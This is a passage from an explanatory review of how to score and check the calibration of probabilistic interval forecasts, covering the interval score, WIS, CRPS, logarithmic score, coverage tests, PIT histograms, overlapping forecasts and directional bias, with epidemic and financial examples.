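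Splitting the score into width and penalties does not always show whether a model's uncertainty was well judged. In the one-week influenza forecasts that Bracher and colleagues compared for the 2016–17 season, a model called KCDE had an average WIS of 0.25 percentage points and another called SARIMA had 0.35. Their intervals were about equally wide, and the difference came from SARIMA's larger penalties. But KCDE's 80% intervals contained every outcome, so they were too wide.

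Even a perfect forecaster gets part of the score from misses. If outcomes follow a standard normal distribution and the forecaster knows this, the ideal 80% interval is 2.56 wide and its expected score is 3.51, so misses contribute about 27% of the score. This share varies with the distribution and the interval level, and Bosse and colleagues warn that it is not clear what the split should look like for a good forecast. They also note that a well-calibrated forecaster can have unequal overprediction and underprediction. For example, if counts are skewed, a few very high outcomes can produce most of the penalties. Formal decompositions of the average score can isolate the part due to miscalibration, but they need many forecasts.

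### Distance from the outcome, and the logarithmic score

The interval score, the WIS and the CRPS are *sensitive to distance*, so a forecast gets credit for putting probability near the outcome even if it missed. The logarithmic score is *local*, because it depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome itself. Bosse and colleagues illustrate the difference with two forecasts of the number of goals in a football match that ends with two. Both give two goals a probability of 0.35, but one puts most of the remaining probability close to two, and the other puts much of it far away. They get the same logarithmic score, but the second has a worse CRPS.

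The two kinds of score can also rank forecasts in opposite orders, as they did in the earlier example with an outcome of 190.

| | Forecast with mean 60 | Forecast with mean 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 31.0 | 26.8 |
| 95% quantile | 118 | 128 |
| WIS (lower is better) | 103.9 | 87.8 |
| Logarithmic score (higher is better) | −9.37 | −9.69 |

The difference between the logarithmic scores corresponds to probabilities of about 8.5 and 6.2 in 100,000 for exactly 190. Bracher and colleagues' hospital-planning argument for the WIS also rests on a modest difference. A planner who prepared for the 95% quantile would have had 128 beds instead of 118, and both are far too few.

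The case for the logarithmic score is strongest where a confident mistake would do serious harm. Bosse and colleagues also use hospital beds as their example, but reach the opposite conclusion, that the logarithmic score may be prudent because one might prefer forecasters to be too cautious. They are concerned with discouraging overconfidence, whereas Bracher and colleagues compare the preparations that two failed forecasts would have prompted. Bracher and colleagues also attribute to Winkler a purely statistical argument that local scores, such as the logarithmic score, suit inference, where the aim is to identify which distribution generated the data and not to decide what to do about it.

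The table shows how much each score penalizes overconfidence when the outcome follows a standard normal distribution. The forecaster gets the mean right but may get the standard deviation wrong. The entries are expected scores, and the sign of the logarithmic score is reversed so that lower is better in every column.

| Forecast standard deviation | IS, 80% interval | CRPS | Logarithmic score, sign reversed |
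|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (too narrow) | 4.44 | 0.61 | 2.23 |
| 1 (correct) | 3.51 | 0.56 | 1.42 |
| 2 (too wide) | 5.16 | 0.66 | 1.74 |

Under the interval score and the CRPS, doubling a forecast's spread is worse than halving it, while under the logarithmic score halving it is much worse. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (2025) proves general versions of these results and finds the same pattern in forecasts of COVID-19 deaths, temperature and retail sales. All of these scores are proper, so they agree on the best forecast, but a forecaster unsure of the right spread has reason to err on the narrow side under the CRPS and on the wide side under the logarithmic score.

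Bosse and colleagues describe the CRPS as treating forecasts that are too wide and forecasts that are too narrow alike. The descriptions differ partly because the comparison depends on how one measures the size of the two errors. Standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.5 are equally far from the correct value of 1, but the wider forecast has a slightly better expected CRPS, 0.59 against 0.61.

For forecasts in quantile form, the WIS is more practical than the logarithmic score, which cannot be computed from quantiles alone. An evaluator would have to guess the shape of the distribution between the quantiles and, worse, beyond them. Bracher and colleagues calculate that with more than 50 states and territories, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have about one outcome a week outside the 98% interval. These few outcomes would strongly affect the average, and their scores would depend on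 the guessed tails. FluSight avoided infinitely bad scores by truncating the logarithmic score at −10, but the truncated score is no longer proper.

In the 2016–17 influenza comparison, every score that Bracher and colleagues tried picked the same three best models. The main disagreement was over two models that had fairly accurate medians but much too little probability in the tails. These models did comparatively well on the WIS and exceptionally badly on the logarithmic score.

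### Why not simply combine coverage and width?

It is tempting to build a score directly from what one wants, such as narrow intervals that contain the right share of outcomes. The best-known attempt is the coverage width-based criterion (CWC), which Khosravi and colleagues used for forecasts of wind power, electricity demand and prices. Its formula is

CWC = average width × (1 + exp(η × shortfall)) if coverage is below the nominal level,

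and simply the average width if it is not. The shortfall is the nominal coverage minus the empirical coverage, and η is a positive number that the evaluator chooses.

Pinson and Tastu (2014), in *Discussion of "Prediction intervals for short-term wind farm generation forecasts"*, showed that the CWC is not proper. They considered outcomes between 0 and 1 that tend to fall near either end. The ideal 90% interval runs from 0.017 to 0.983, and its CWC is its width, 0.966. A forecaster with no skill can instead report the whole range from 0 to 1 on a random 90% of occasions and the single point 0.5 on the other 10%. These intervals also contain 90% of the outcomes, but their average width is only 0.9, so the CWC ranks this forecaster above the ideal one.

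The interval score ranks them correctly. The ideal interval has an expected score of 0.98, barely more than its width, because the misses are tiny. The sham forecaster's expected score is 1.65, because on the days when the report is a single point, the outcome is on average 0.375 away, and at this level the score adds a penalty of 20 per unit of distance.

The trick works because the CWC depends on coverage only as an average over all forecasts, so it doesn't matter which intervals missed or by how much. The score also more than doubles if coverage falls from exactly 90% to just below it. A forecaster who always reports a single point has an average interval width of zero, so the CWC is zero, the best possible value, however bad the forecasts are.

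*Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* (Schweizer, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for undercoverage to the Winkler score, with some tolerance for small shortfalls. The Winkler score already penalizes undercoverage, by exactly enough that forecasters expect to score best when they report the interval they believe. A second penalty may give them a reason to report wider intervals than they believe, since even a well-calibrated forecaster will fall short of the nominal coverage by chance in some samples. It is safer to rank forecasters on the unmodified score and report coverage beside it.

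### Intervals that are not central

The interval score assumes that the forecaster reports a central interval, with equal probability below and above it. Many distributions have a shorter interval that contains the same probability. For example, if a forecaster's distribution for a count is exponential with a mean of 100, small values are the most likely, and the shortest 80% interval runs from 0 to about 161, while the central one runs from about 11 to 230.

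Some forecasting methods produce the shortest interval, and a forecaster might reasonably prefer it, but the interval score would penalize her for reporting it. If her distribution is right, the shortest interval has an expected score of about 361, compared with about 325 for the central interval, even though the shortest is 59 narrower. Its score is higher because all of its misses are on the high side, where outcomes fall far from the interval.

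One might hope to find a different score that rewards an honest report of the shortest interval. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, proved that for many practically relevant sets of distributions, none exists. One of their examples shows why. Let the level be 80%, and consider two distributions:

- A puts 80% of its probability evenly between 0 and 1, and the remaining 20% between 2 and 5. Its shortest interval is 0 to 1.
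- B puts 80% evenly between 0 and 2, and the remaining 20% between 2 and 5. Its shortest interval is 0 to 2.

Now suppose a forecaster is almost sure of A but gives B a small probability. The range from 0 to 1 then contains slightly less than 80%, so her shortest 80% interval is 0 to 2, however small the probability of B. Under a valid score, 0 to 2 must therefore have a better expected score than 0 to 1. But if she were certain of A, 0 to 1 would have the better expected score by some definite amount, and expected scores change only gradually as the probability of B increases. So if that probability is small enough, 0 to 1 must still have the better expected score, which is a contradiction.

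The proof applies to sets of distributions that contain examples like these. Brehmer and Gneiting have similar results for counts, but they leave open whether a valid score exists for mixtures of normal distributions, which some forecasters use.

Central intervals are pairs of quantiles, and many proper scores exist for them. Brehmer and Gneiting proved that the interval score is essentially the only one with two natural properties. It treats misses above and below the interval alike, and it stays the same when the same number is added to the forecast and the outcome. Because of the second property, one-week-ahead forecasts of new cases and of cumulative cases get the same score.

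Low counts need some care even with central intervals. Brehmer and Gneiting take an outcome that is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. Four different intervals qualify as central 80% intervals:

| Interval | Probability inside | Width | Expected penalty | Expected interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 80% | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 to 2 | 90% | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 to 3 | 90% | 2 | 1 | 3 |
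| 0 to 3 | 100% | 3 | 0 | 3 |

All four are equally good under the interval score, so a perfect forecaster could have anywhere from 80% to 100% coverage. This makes the score more reliable than coverage for places that report only a few cases a week.

### Plotting width against misses

Another way to address the limits of a single number is to plot its components. Milanesi, Capelletti and colleagues (2026) do this in *An Interval–Score ROC Curve for Assessment, Calibration and Ensembling of Probabilistic Forecasts*. They adapt the ROC curve, which shows how a yes-or-no classifier's rates of correct detections and false alarms change together as its threshold changes. For each interval level a forecaster issues, they plot the average width on one axis and the average distance by which outcomes missed the interval on the other, counting a hit as zero. Wider intervals have smaller average misses,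 so each forecaster's curve slopes downward.

The interval score is then

IS = average width + (2/α) × average miss distance.

Points with the same score lie on a straight line with slope −α/2. A forecaster's best interval for a given α is where the line closest to the origin still touches the forecaster's curve. Milanesi and colleagues prove that the curve of the true distribution bends smoothly towards the origin, and that no forecaster's point can be better on both axes than a point on it. If one forecaster's curve is below another's everywhere, its intervals are better at every level once relabelled.

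The relabelling is a form of recalibration. One forecaster in the earlier table used a standard deviation of 0.5 when the correct one was 1. Her 80% interval contains only about 48% of outcomes and has an expected score of 4.44. The curve would show that her best interval for the 80% level is the one she labels as 99%, which has an expected score of 3.51, the same as the ideal forecaster's. Her forecasts had the right information about where the outcome would be, and only the labels were wrong. The ordinary interval score cannot separate the information in a forecast from the accuracy of its labels.

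When two forecasters' curves cross, one is better for narrow intervals and the other for wide ones. Milanesi and colleagues propose combining them by using each forecaster at the levels where it is better. The combined 80% interval may not contain the 50% interval, in which case they suggest a further correction.

The method is new, and the paper demonstrates it only on simulated data. Different distributions can have the same curve, as normal and Laplace forecasts with the same median do, although their tails differ. The relabelling also has to be learned from past outcomes, so with a dozen forecasts per horizon it could easily fit noise. An evaluator would have to estimate it on earlier forecasts and test it on later ones.

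## Measuring coverage and judging whether a gap is real

The *empirical coverage* of a forecaster's intervals is the share of outcomes that fell inside them. For n forecasts at one level and one horizon,

coverage = (number of outcomes with l ≤ y ≤ u) / n.

*Coverage deviation* is empirical coverage minus nominal coverage. If 14 of 20 outcomes fall inside the 80% intervals, coverage is 70% and the deviation is −10 percentage points, which suggests that the intervals are too narrow. Evaluators should compute coverage separately for each horizon, because intervals that are too wide at one week and too narrow at four weeks can have the right coverage overall. Averaging deviations over levels can also hide errors. If the 50% intervals contain 58% of outcomes and the 95% intervals contain 87%, the average deviation is zero, although the 50% intervals are too wide and the 95% intervals are too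 narrow.

Coverage doesn't measure how far an outcome falls outside its interval. *Evaluating a prediction interval*, a tutorial for a Python forecasting package, works through six 95% intervals, five of which contain the outcome, so coverage is 83%. The sixth interval was 20,705 wide and began at 37,520, which was 57 above the outcome of 37,463. Coverage would be the same if the interval had missed by 10,000.

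### Counting the two tails separately

A central 80% interval should have 10% of outcomes below it and 10% above it. *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts* (Allen, Burnello and Ziegel, 2025) points out that the usual coverage check doesn't test this, and defines calibration by the share of outcomes in each tail instead of by total coverage.

Suppose three forecasters each make 40 one-week forecasts and report five quantiles. The table counts where the outcomes fell.

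| Position of the outcome | Expected | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Forecaster C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 10% quantile | 4 | 5 | 0 | 9 |
| 10% to 25% | 6 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| 25% to 50% | 10 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| 50% to 75% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| 75% to 90% | 6 | 7 | 12 | 5 |
| Above the 90% quantile | 4 | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| Coverage of the 80% interval | 80% | 80% | 80% | 55% |

A and B both have exactly the right coverage. But all eight of B's misses are above the interval, which would happen less than 1% of the time if misses were equally likely to fall above or below it. A hospital that staffed for B's 90% quantile would have run short in 20% of weeks instead of the intended 10%.

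### Quantile coverage and the PIT histogram

*Quantile coverage* is the share of outcomes at or below a given quantile, and for a calibrated forecaster it equals the quantile's level. The five quantiles have levels of 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. B's coverage at these levels is 0%, 5%, 25%, 50% and 80%. Every share is too small, so B's distribution is too low. C's coverage is 22.5%, 35%, 50%, 65% and 77.5%. Its median is right, but its other quantiles are too close to the median.

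The *probability integral transform* (PIT) extends this to every level. It is F(y), the probability the forecaster gave to outcomes no higher than the one that occurred, so an outcome at the 90% quantile has a PIT value of 0.9. If the forecasts are calibrated, the PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and their histogram is flat apart from random variation. The counts in the table are a coarse PIT histogram. Because the bins have different widths, one should divide each count by its expected value before plotting it.

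The shape of the histogram indicates what is wrong:

- A U shape, as for C, means that the distributions are too narrow, because too many outcomes fall in the tails.
- A hump in the middle means that they are too wide.
- A slope with the high bars on the right, as for B, means that the forecasts are too low. High bars on the left mean that they are too high.

These shapes can occur together. Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management*, found a "butterfly", with a bump in the middle and a wing on each side, when they forecast simulated financial returns with a normal distribution. The returns had more values near the centre and in the tails than a normal distribution would produce.

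Weather services often issue an ensemble, a set of possible outcomes, instead of a distribution. The equivalent for an ensemble is the *rank histogram*, which counts how often the observed outcome ranked lowest, second lowest and so on among the ensemble members. Its shapes have the same meanings.

PIT values need an adjustment when the outcome is a count. If a forecaster gives zero cases a probability of 0.6 and zero cases occur, F(y) is 0.6, even though no lower outcome was possible. The standard solution is to draw the PIT value at random between 0 and 0.6. Without this step, even a perfect forecaster's histogram would have gaps and spikes.

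A flat histogram does not prove that the forecasts are good. In the same study, Diebold and colleagues simulated 8,000 daily returns whose volatility changed over time. They estimated the long-run distribution from the first 4,000 and used it as the forecast for every remaining day. The histogram was almost perfectly flat, but the forecasts were too wide in calm periods and too narrow in turbulent ones. They found the fault only by checking whether PIT values far from the middle tended to follow one another.

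Biases in opposite directions can also cancel out over time, as Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026) warn in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*. Suppose outcomes follow a standard normal distribution, and a forecaster's predictions are centred one unit too high for half the year and one unit too low for the other half, with a standard deviation of 1.41. The 80% intervals contain 79% of outcomes and the 90% intervals contain 91%. In each half of the year, about 21% of outcomes fall outside the 80% interval, nearly all below it when the forecasts are too high and nearly all above it when they are too low. A plot of PIT values against time would show this pattern, while the histogram would look nearly flat.

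### Why coverage cannot rank forecasters

A forecaster who knows nothing about the outcome can reach the right coverage by randomly mixing extremely wide and narrow intervals. If the wide intervals are unbounded, her average interval score is infinite.

Engle and Manganelli (1999) showed in *CAViaR* that such a forecaster also passes tests of whether misses cluster in time. Their subject was *value at risk*, the loss a bank expects to exceed on only a small share of days, such as 1%. If the bank reports a huge figure on most days and an absurdly low one on a random 1% of days, its losses exceed the figure on 1% of days, with no pattern in time. But anyone who sees the figure knows almost for certain whether that day's loss will exceed it.

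Their dynamic quantile test regresses the misses on earlier misses and on the forecast itself. If the forecast is good, neither should help predict a miss. The test exposes the sham forecaster because the reported figure predicts the misses almost perfectly. But it tests only calibration, and a forecaster who always issues the long-run distribution could pass it if the outcomes were independent over time, so ranking forecasters still requires a proper score.

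### How far chance alone moves coverage

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's empirical coverage will rarely equal the nominal coverage exactly. If the n forecasts are independent and the true coverage is c, the standard error of empirical coverage is √(c(1 − c)/n). The table gives it in percentage points.

| Nominal level | 24 forecasts | 52 forecasts | 200 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10.2 | 6.9 | 3.5 |
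| 80% | 8.2 | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| 90% | 6.1 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 95% | 4.4 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

Over a winter season of 24 weekly forecasts, the coverage of 90% intervals has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. A calibrated forecaster would cover all 24 outcomes in 8% of seasons and 18 or fewer (75% or less) in about 3%, so coverage from 79% to 100% is unsurprising. In the tutorial's example of six 95% intervals, calibrated intervals would miss at least once 26% of the time, so the 12-point gap is very weak evidence of miscalibration.

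The distribution of observed coverage is lopsided at high nominal levels. For a 95% interval, for example, observed coverage can be at most 5 points too high but can be much further below 95%. With few forecasts, exact binomial probabilities are therefore better than adding and subtracting two standard errors.

### Forecasts that share the same surprises

The table assumes independent forecasts, but forecasts made several weeks ahead usually overlap. A four-week forecast made on 7 January can miss because of surprises in any of the four weeks ending 14 January to 4 February. One made a week later can miss because of surprises in the weeks ending 21 January to 11 February. The two forecasts share three weeks, so an unexpected surge in late January is likely to make both miss.

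One can calculate how much this matters in a simple case. Suppose the weekly surprises are independent, normally distributed and add up, and the forecaster knows their distribution exactly. The errors of four-week forecasts made one, two and three weeks apart then have correlations of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. For 90% intervals, the correlations between misses are smaller, about 0.38, 0.16 and 0.04. From the fourth week on there is no correlation. The variance of coverage is

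c(1 − c)/n × [1 + 2 × the sum over lags k from 1 to h − 1 of (1 − k/n) × r(k)],

where h is the horizon and r(k) is the correlation between misses k weeks apart. With 24 forecasts, the bracket comes to about 2.1. The standard error rises from 6 points to about 9, as if there were only 11 or 12 independent forecasts. This is for an ideal forecaster. For a real forecaster who is slow to notice a change in trend, the misses would cluster more.

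Forecasts for different places in the same week are not independent either, because a new variant or a holiday affects many of them at once. If m places have an average correlation of r between their misses, the variance of coverage increases by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × r. With 50 states, 24 weeks and a correlation of 0.2, the standard error for 90% coverage is about 2.8 percentage points, compared with 0.9 if the 1,200 one-week forecasts were independent. More weeks would reduce the standard error, but more places would hardly help, because even an unlimited number would only bring it down to 2.7 points.

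### The Kupiec and Christoffersen tests

Formal tests of coverage come mostly from finance, where regulators need to know whether a bank's value at risk is honest. Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, proposed the standard test of the total number of misses. If x of n intervals miss, the miss rate is p = x/n and the nominal miss rate is α, the statistic is

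2 × [x × log(p/α) + (n − x) × log((1 − p)/(1 − α))].

The coverage test statistic is zero when the observed miss rate equals the nominal rate, and grows as the observed rate moves away from it. If the true coverage is correct, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom in large samples, so a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

With 24 forecasts and 90% intervals, five misses give a statistic of 2.5, which is not significant at the 5% level, although coverage is only 79%. Six misses give 4.4, which is significant. Zero misses give 5.1, which is also significant, even though a calibrated forecaster has an 8% chance of this result. *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures* (Campbell, 2005) notes that the formula is undefined when there are no misses because it contains the logarithm of zero. The value of 5.1 follows the usual convention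 of setting that term to zero. The test would wrongly reject about 11% of calibrated forecasters instead of 5%. If the 90% intervals really cover only 80% of outcomes, the test has only about a 35% chance of rejecting them.

A coverage test can miss a real gap even with a large sample. Campbell reports Kupiec's calculation that, with a year of daily data, the test has only about a 65% chance of catching a bank that reports its 3% value at risk as its 1% value at risk. With two years of data, the chance rises to about 90%.

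Testing each tail separately can give a clearer answer. With 90% intervals, five misses out of 24 are not significant in total. But if all five outcomes were above their intervals, the result is significant, because a calibrated forecaster averages only 1.2 such misses in 24 forecasts and has five or more only 0.6% of the time.

Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, argued that the right number of misses is not enough when volatility changes, because a forecaster who ignores the changes will miss in bursts. His independence test compares the miss rate in periods after a miss with the miss rate after a hit. Let n01 be the number of times a miss followed a hit, n11 the number of times a miss followed a miss, and define n00 and n10 in the same way for hits. The two miss rates are

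π0 = n01 / (n00 + n01) and π1 = n11 / (n10 + n11),

and π is the overall rate. The statistic is twice the difference between the log-likelihood of the sequence with two separate rates and its log-likelihood with the single rate π.

Suppose the five misses out of 24 all came in weeks 10 to 14. A miss then followed a miss four times out of five, but followed a hit only once in 18 times. The independence statistic is 11.4, well above the 5% threshold of 3.84, although Kupiec's test was not significant. *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates* (Lopez, 1998) describes the joint test, which adds the two statistics and compares the sum with a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, whose 5% threshold is 5.99.

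Lopez simulated 250 days of returns with changing volatility and applied the joint test to several wrong models. The rejection rate was 56% for a model that assumed constant volatility. It was only 7%, barely above the 5% expected by chance, for a model that estimated volatility with an exponentially weighted moving average, which gives recent returns the most weight. That model's volatilities were close to the true ones, so failing to reject it did little harm in this case.

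The test also looks only at neighbouring periods. *Evaluating interval forecasts of high-frequency financial data* (Clements and Taylor, 2003) shows that the test is inappropriate when volatility follows a regular cycle, such as one over the trading day, and uses a regression-based test instead.

### Why the independence test fails beyond one step

Christoffersen's test assumes that a calibrated forecaster's misses are independent. This is true one step ahead, because she learns the outcome of each forecast before making the next and can take it into account. With weekly forecasts made four weeks ahead, she makes three more forecasts before she learns whether the first was right, so her misses can be correlated even if she is calibrated.

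In the simple case above, where weekly surprises add up, the ideal four-week forecaster misses 44% of the time after a miss and 6% of the time after a hit. Over two years of weekly forecasts, the independence statistic would average about 10, so the test would usually reject even this ideal forecaster.

Grob and colleagues use the correct, weaker requirement, defining forecasts as calibrated at horizon h if each PIT value is uniformly distributed given all the PIT values at least h steps earlier. This definition doesn't restrict the dependence between closer values. *Assessing the reliability of ensemble forecasting systems under serial dependence* (Bröcker, 2018) proves the corresponding result for rank histograms and shows that the usual test of whether the histogram is flat is valid only one step ahead. Kupiec's test has the same problem, because the number of misses varies more than the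 test allows for when forecasts overlap.

### Ways to handle the overlap

The simplest remedy is to use every h-th origin. Four-week-ahead forecasts from weeks 1, 5 and 9, for example, do not overlap, so the ordinary tests apply. Diebold and colleagues suggest dividing all the forecasts into h such groups, testing each at a significance level of 5% divided by h, and rejecting calibration if any group fails. They consider this adequate for huge financial datasets, but it is nearly useless for a single season. Twenty-four weekly origins give four groups of six, and at the required level of 1.25%, a group of 90% intervals would fail only if at least four of its six forecasts missed.

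Overlap is a bigger problem when forecasts are frequent compared with the horizon. *Real-time VaR Calculations for Crypto Derivatives in kdb+/q* (2023) evaluates 413 hourly forecasts of losses over the next day. Removing the overlap would require splitting them into 24 groups of about 17, with the forecasts in each group a day apart. Even when a group is too small for a test, an evaluator should estimate coverage from all the forecasts and use the spaced groups only to judge how uncertain that estimate is.

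Another remedy is to keep every forecast and correct the standard error with the variance formula above, using correlations estimated from the data. For a calibrated forecaster, only the correlations at lags up to h − 1 matter. Bröcker's test applies this idea to the whole rank histogram. It requires enough data to estimate the correlations, and two or three misses in a season are too few.

A *block bootstrap* estimates how much the coverage varies without requiring the evaluator to specify the correlations. The evaluator draws blocks of consecutive origins at random, with replacement, until the sample is as long as the original, then recomputes the coverage, and repeats this a few thousand times. The blocks must be longer than the horizon, and each week should keep all its places together to preserve the effect of surprises they share. *Volatility in Prediction Markets* (2026) similarly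 resamples whole events for betting contracts, because contracts on the same event may react to the same news. With 24 weeks and blocks of six, there are only about four separate blocks, so the result is rough.

*Volatility in Prediction Markets* also avoids pooling all the contracts in Christoffersen's test, because differences between contracts can look like clustering in time. For example, suppose one region misses 2% of the time and another 40%, both at random. In the pooled data, the miss rate is 38% after a miss and 16% after a hit, because most misses come from the second region. Testing each series separately avoids this problem. *Probabilistic forecasting with a hybrid Factor-QRA approach* (2023) tests electricity price forecasts separately for each of the 24 delivery hours, over at least 778 days.

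An ordinary calibration test repeated every week will eventually reject a calibrated forecaster. Grob and colleagues instead use *e-values*, non-negative numbers whose expected value is at most 1 if the forecasts are calibrated. At horizon 1, the evaluator multiplies the e-values over time and rejects calibration if the product ever reaches 20, which keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below 5% however often she checks. At a longer horizon h, she keeps h separate products, each for non-overlapping forecasts, and averages the highest value each has reached. She rejects calibration if this average passes a higher threshold, about 75 at a horizon of four.

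The method was applied to inflation forecasts for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland at 1, 3, 6 and 12 months. Simple "no change" and autoregressive models were mostly calibrated. More elaborate Bayesian models tended to be overconfident, and their failures clustered in episodes such as the 2008 financial crisis in the United States and the inflation surge after the pandemic in the euro area. Full-sample tests did not consistently detect failures limited to certain periods and horizons.

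Bosse and colleagues advise against formal tests of calibration in most applied settings because the PIT values are often correlated. This seems right for epidemic forecasts, where a season provides a few dozen overlapping weeks. Valid tests exist, but they need more data. *Uniform reliability tests for forecasting systems with small lead time* (2020) finds appreciable power with 730 pairs of forecasts and outcomes, which is two years of daily weather forecasts. For a weekly hub, it is more useful to plot coverage by level and horizon with a bootstrap interval and to note the number of separate weeks. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *Spectral Similarity Weights for Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, report bootstrap intervals for forecasts of nine series from 36 origins and find no difference in coverage error between their new method for building intervals and a simpler one.

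### Conditional coverage

Coverage can be right on average but too low during important periods. For example, if 80% intervals contain 95% of outcomes in the two-thirds of weeks when an epidemic is stable and 50% in the third when it is growing, overall coverage is 80%. Conditional coverage is the coverage within a subset of forecasts, such as those for weeks of growth. Evaluators usually check it by splitting the forecasts by period, region or interval width.

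The split has to use information that was available at the forecast origin. If an evaluator selects the weeks in which admissions turned out unexpectedly high, even an ideal forecaster will have too many misses above the interval, because those weeks were chosen for being surprising. Splitting by whether admissions had risen in the two weeks before the origin avoids this. Each group is smaller than the whole, so its standard error is larger, and with enough groups one of them will look bad by chance.

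Allen and colleagues discuss a version that requires no choice of groups. It applies autocalibration, introduced earlier for whole distributions, to intervals. Whenever a forecaster issues a particular interval, a fraction α/2 of outcomes should fall below it and α/2 above it, so that users can take the interval at face value. This is hard to check directly because a forecaster rarely issues the same interval twice. They therefore use a slightly weaker condition, *isotonic calibration*, which compares each interval with others that are higher or lower.

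### Splitting the score into uncertainty, discrimination and miscalibration

Their method divides the average interval score into three terms:

average IS = UNC − DSC + MCB.

It needs two reference forecasts. The first is a single fixed interval, from the α/2 to the 1 − α/2 quantile of all the outcomes in the evaluation. The second is a recalibrated version of the forecaster's intervals. A statistical method called isotonic distributional regression produces it by estimating the distribution of outcomes for each interval, on the assumption that when both ends of an interval are higher, outcomes tend to be higher too. The terms are then:

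- Uncertainty (UNC) is the average score of the fixed interval. It depends only on the outcomes and is the same for every forecaster.
- Discrimination (DSC) is how much the recalibrated intervals improve on the fixed one. It measures the information in the forecasts.
- Miscalibration (MCB) is how much worse the original intervals score than the recalibrated ones. It measures what the forecaster loses by stating that information wrongly.

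Allen and colleagues tested this using 90% intervals on 1,000 forecasts simulated in the same setting as Gneiting and colleagues' four weather forecasters. They added a forecaster who is one unit too high or too low at random, and one who always gets the sign of the mean wrong.

| Forecaster | Average interval score | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 4.23 | 88% | 3.29 |
| Unfocused | 4.56 | 89% | 3.68 |
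| Climatological | 5.92 | 91% | 4.65 |
| Biased by one unit | 6.55 | 73% | 3.29 |
| Sign reversed | 14.55 | 56% | 3.29 |

For the climatological forecaster, DSC and MCB are both zero, so her score equals UNC, about 5.9. The ideal forecaster's score is about 1.7 lower, and this difference is her discrimination minus a small miscalibration caused only by the finite sample. The sign-reversed forecaster also has zero discrimination, so her miscalibration is about 14.55 − 5.92 = 8.6. The unfocused forecaster has nearly correct coverage but is not conditionally calibrated, and the miscalibration term reflects this.

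Intervals can have correct coverage and a short average width but still score poorly. Allen and colleagues compared eight methods for predicting how many comments a Facebook post would receive, using 8,190 posts. A random forest that adapted its intervals to each post had 90% coverage, an average width of 1.62 and an interval score of 7.56. A neural network that predicted quantiles directly had 89% coverage, an average width of 1.57 and an interval score of 4.34. For 90% intervals, the score is the average width plus 20 times the average miss distance, so the random forest's average miss distance was about twice the neural network's. The random forest's intervals were informative but had high miscalibration.

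Allen and colleagues recommend an effective sample size of at least 500 for the decomposition, which is hard to reach with forecasts at several lead times because overlapping forecasts reduce the effective sample size. Even without overlap, a weekly forecast for one place would take almost ten years to reach 500. Pooling many places increases the effective sample size, but by less than the number of places suggests if their forecast errors are correlated.

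The method also has to put intervals in order, which it can do only when one has both ends higher than the other. In the invented submission of 7 January, the 80% intervals run from 101 to 142, 94 to 167, 84 to 196 and 74 to 225. Each contains the one before, so the method cannot order any two of them. An evaluator should therefore apply the decomposition to each horizon separately, which leaves fewer forecasts for each.

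Too few comparable intervals can distort the terms. In another of the paper's datasets, 433 pupils' test scores, only 51% of one method's pairs of intervals were comparable. Allen and colleagues attribute the method's high discrimination and high miscalibration to this. The assumption that higher intervals go with higher outcomes also explains why the sign-reversed forecaster gets no credit for discrimination, although anyone who knew about the reversal could turn her forecasts into ideal ones.

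## Measuring directional bias

Coverage does not show whether a forecaster tends to be too high or too low. The usual measure of this *directional bias* in epidemic forecasting takes the probability that the forecaster gave to values above the outcome and subtracts the probability she gave to values below it. For a continuous quantity, this is

bias = 1 − 2 × F(y),

where F(y) is the PIT value, the forecast probability of at most y. A value of 1 means that the whole distribution was above the outcome, so the forecast was too high. A value of −1 means that it was all below the outcome, and 0 means that the outcome was at the median. If the outcome is at the 90% quantile, the forecaster gave 10% to higher values and 90% to lower ones, and the bias is −0.8.

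A forecaster's average bias is therefore 1 minus twice her average PIT value. If she is calibrated, her bias averages zero in the long run, but the individual values are spread evenly between −1 and 1.

### Counts and the y + 1 misprint

If the outcome is a count, the forecaster may give a large probability to exactly the number that occurs, and this probability is neither too high nor too low. Funk, Camacho and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts*, therefore define the bias as

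bias = 1 − (P(y) + P(y − 1)),

where P(y) is the forecast probability of at most y cases. This equals the probability of more than y cases minus the probability of fewer than y.

Suppose a forecaster assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to zero, one and two cases. If no cases occur, the bias is 1 − (0.6 + 0) = 0.4. For one case it is −0.5, and for two cases −0.9. If her probabilities are right, the average bias is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, as it should be.

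Some documentation of the R package scoringutils, including the 2022 paper by Bosse and colleagues and a guide to the package's scoring rules that Bosse updated in April 2026, gives y + 1 instead of y − 1. With that formula, the perfect forecaster in the example would have an average bias of −0.67 and would seem to underpredict badly. The error was only ever in the documentation, as recent release notes for scoringutils confirm. An older version of the source code, Bosse's *R/bias.R*, uses y − 1 below a comment that gives y + 1. The current manual, *Package 'scoringutils'*, by Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, has the right formula. Anyone who wrote their own code from the documents with the error should check it.

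When a forecast consists of random samples, the bias is the share of samples above the outcome minus the share below it. Rounding can make samples equal the outcome, and scoringutils now counts half of these as below it. The older code counted all of them as below, so a forecast whose samples all equalled the outcome would have had a bias of −1 despite being right.

### Computing bias from quantiles

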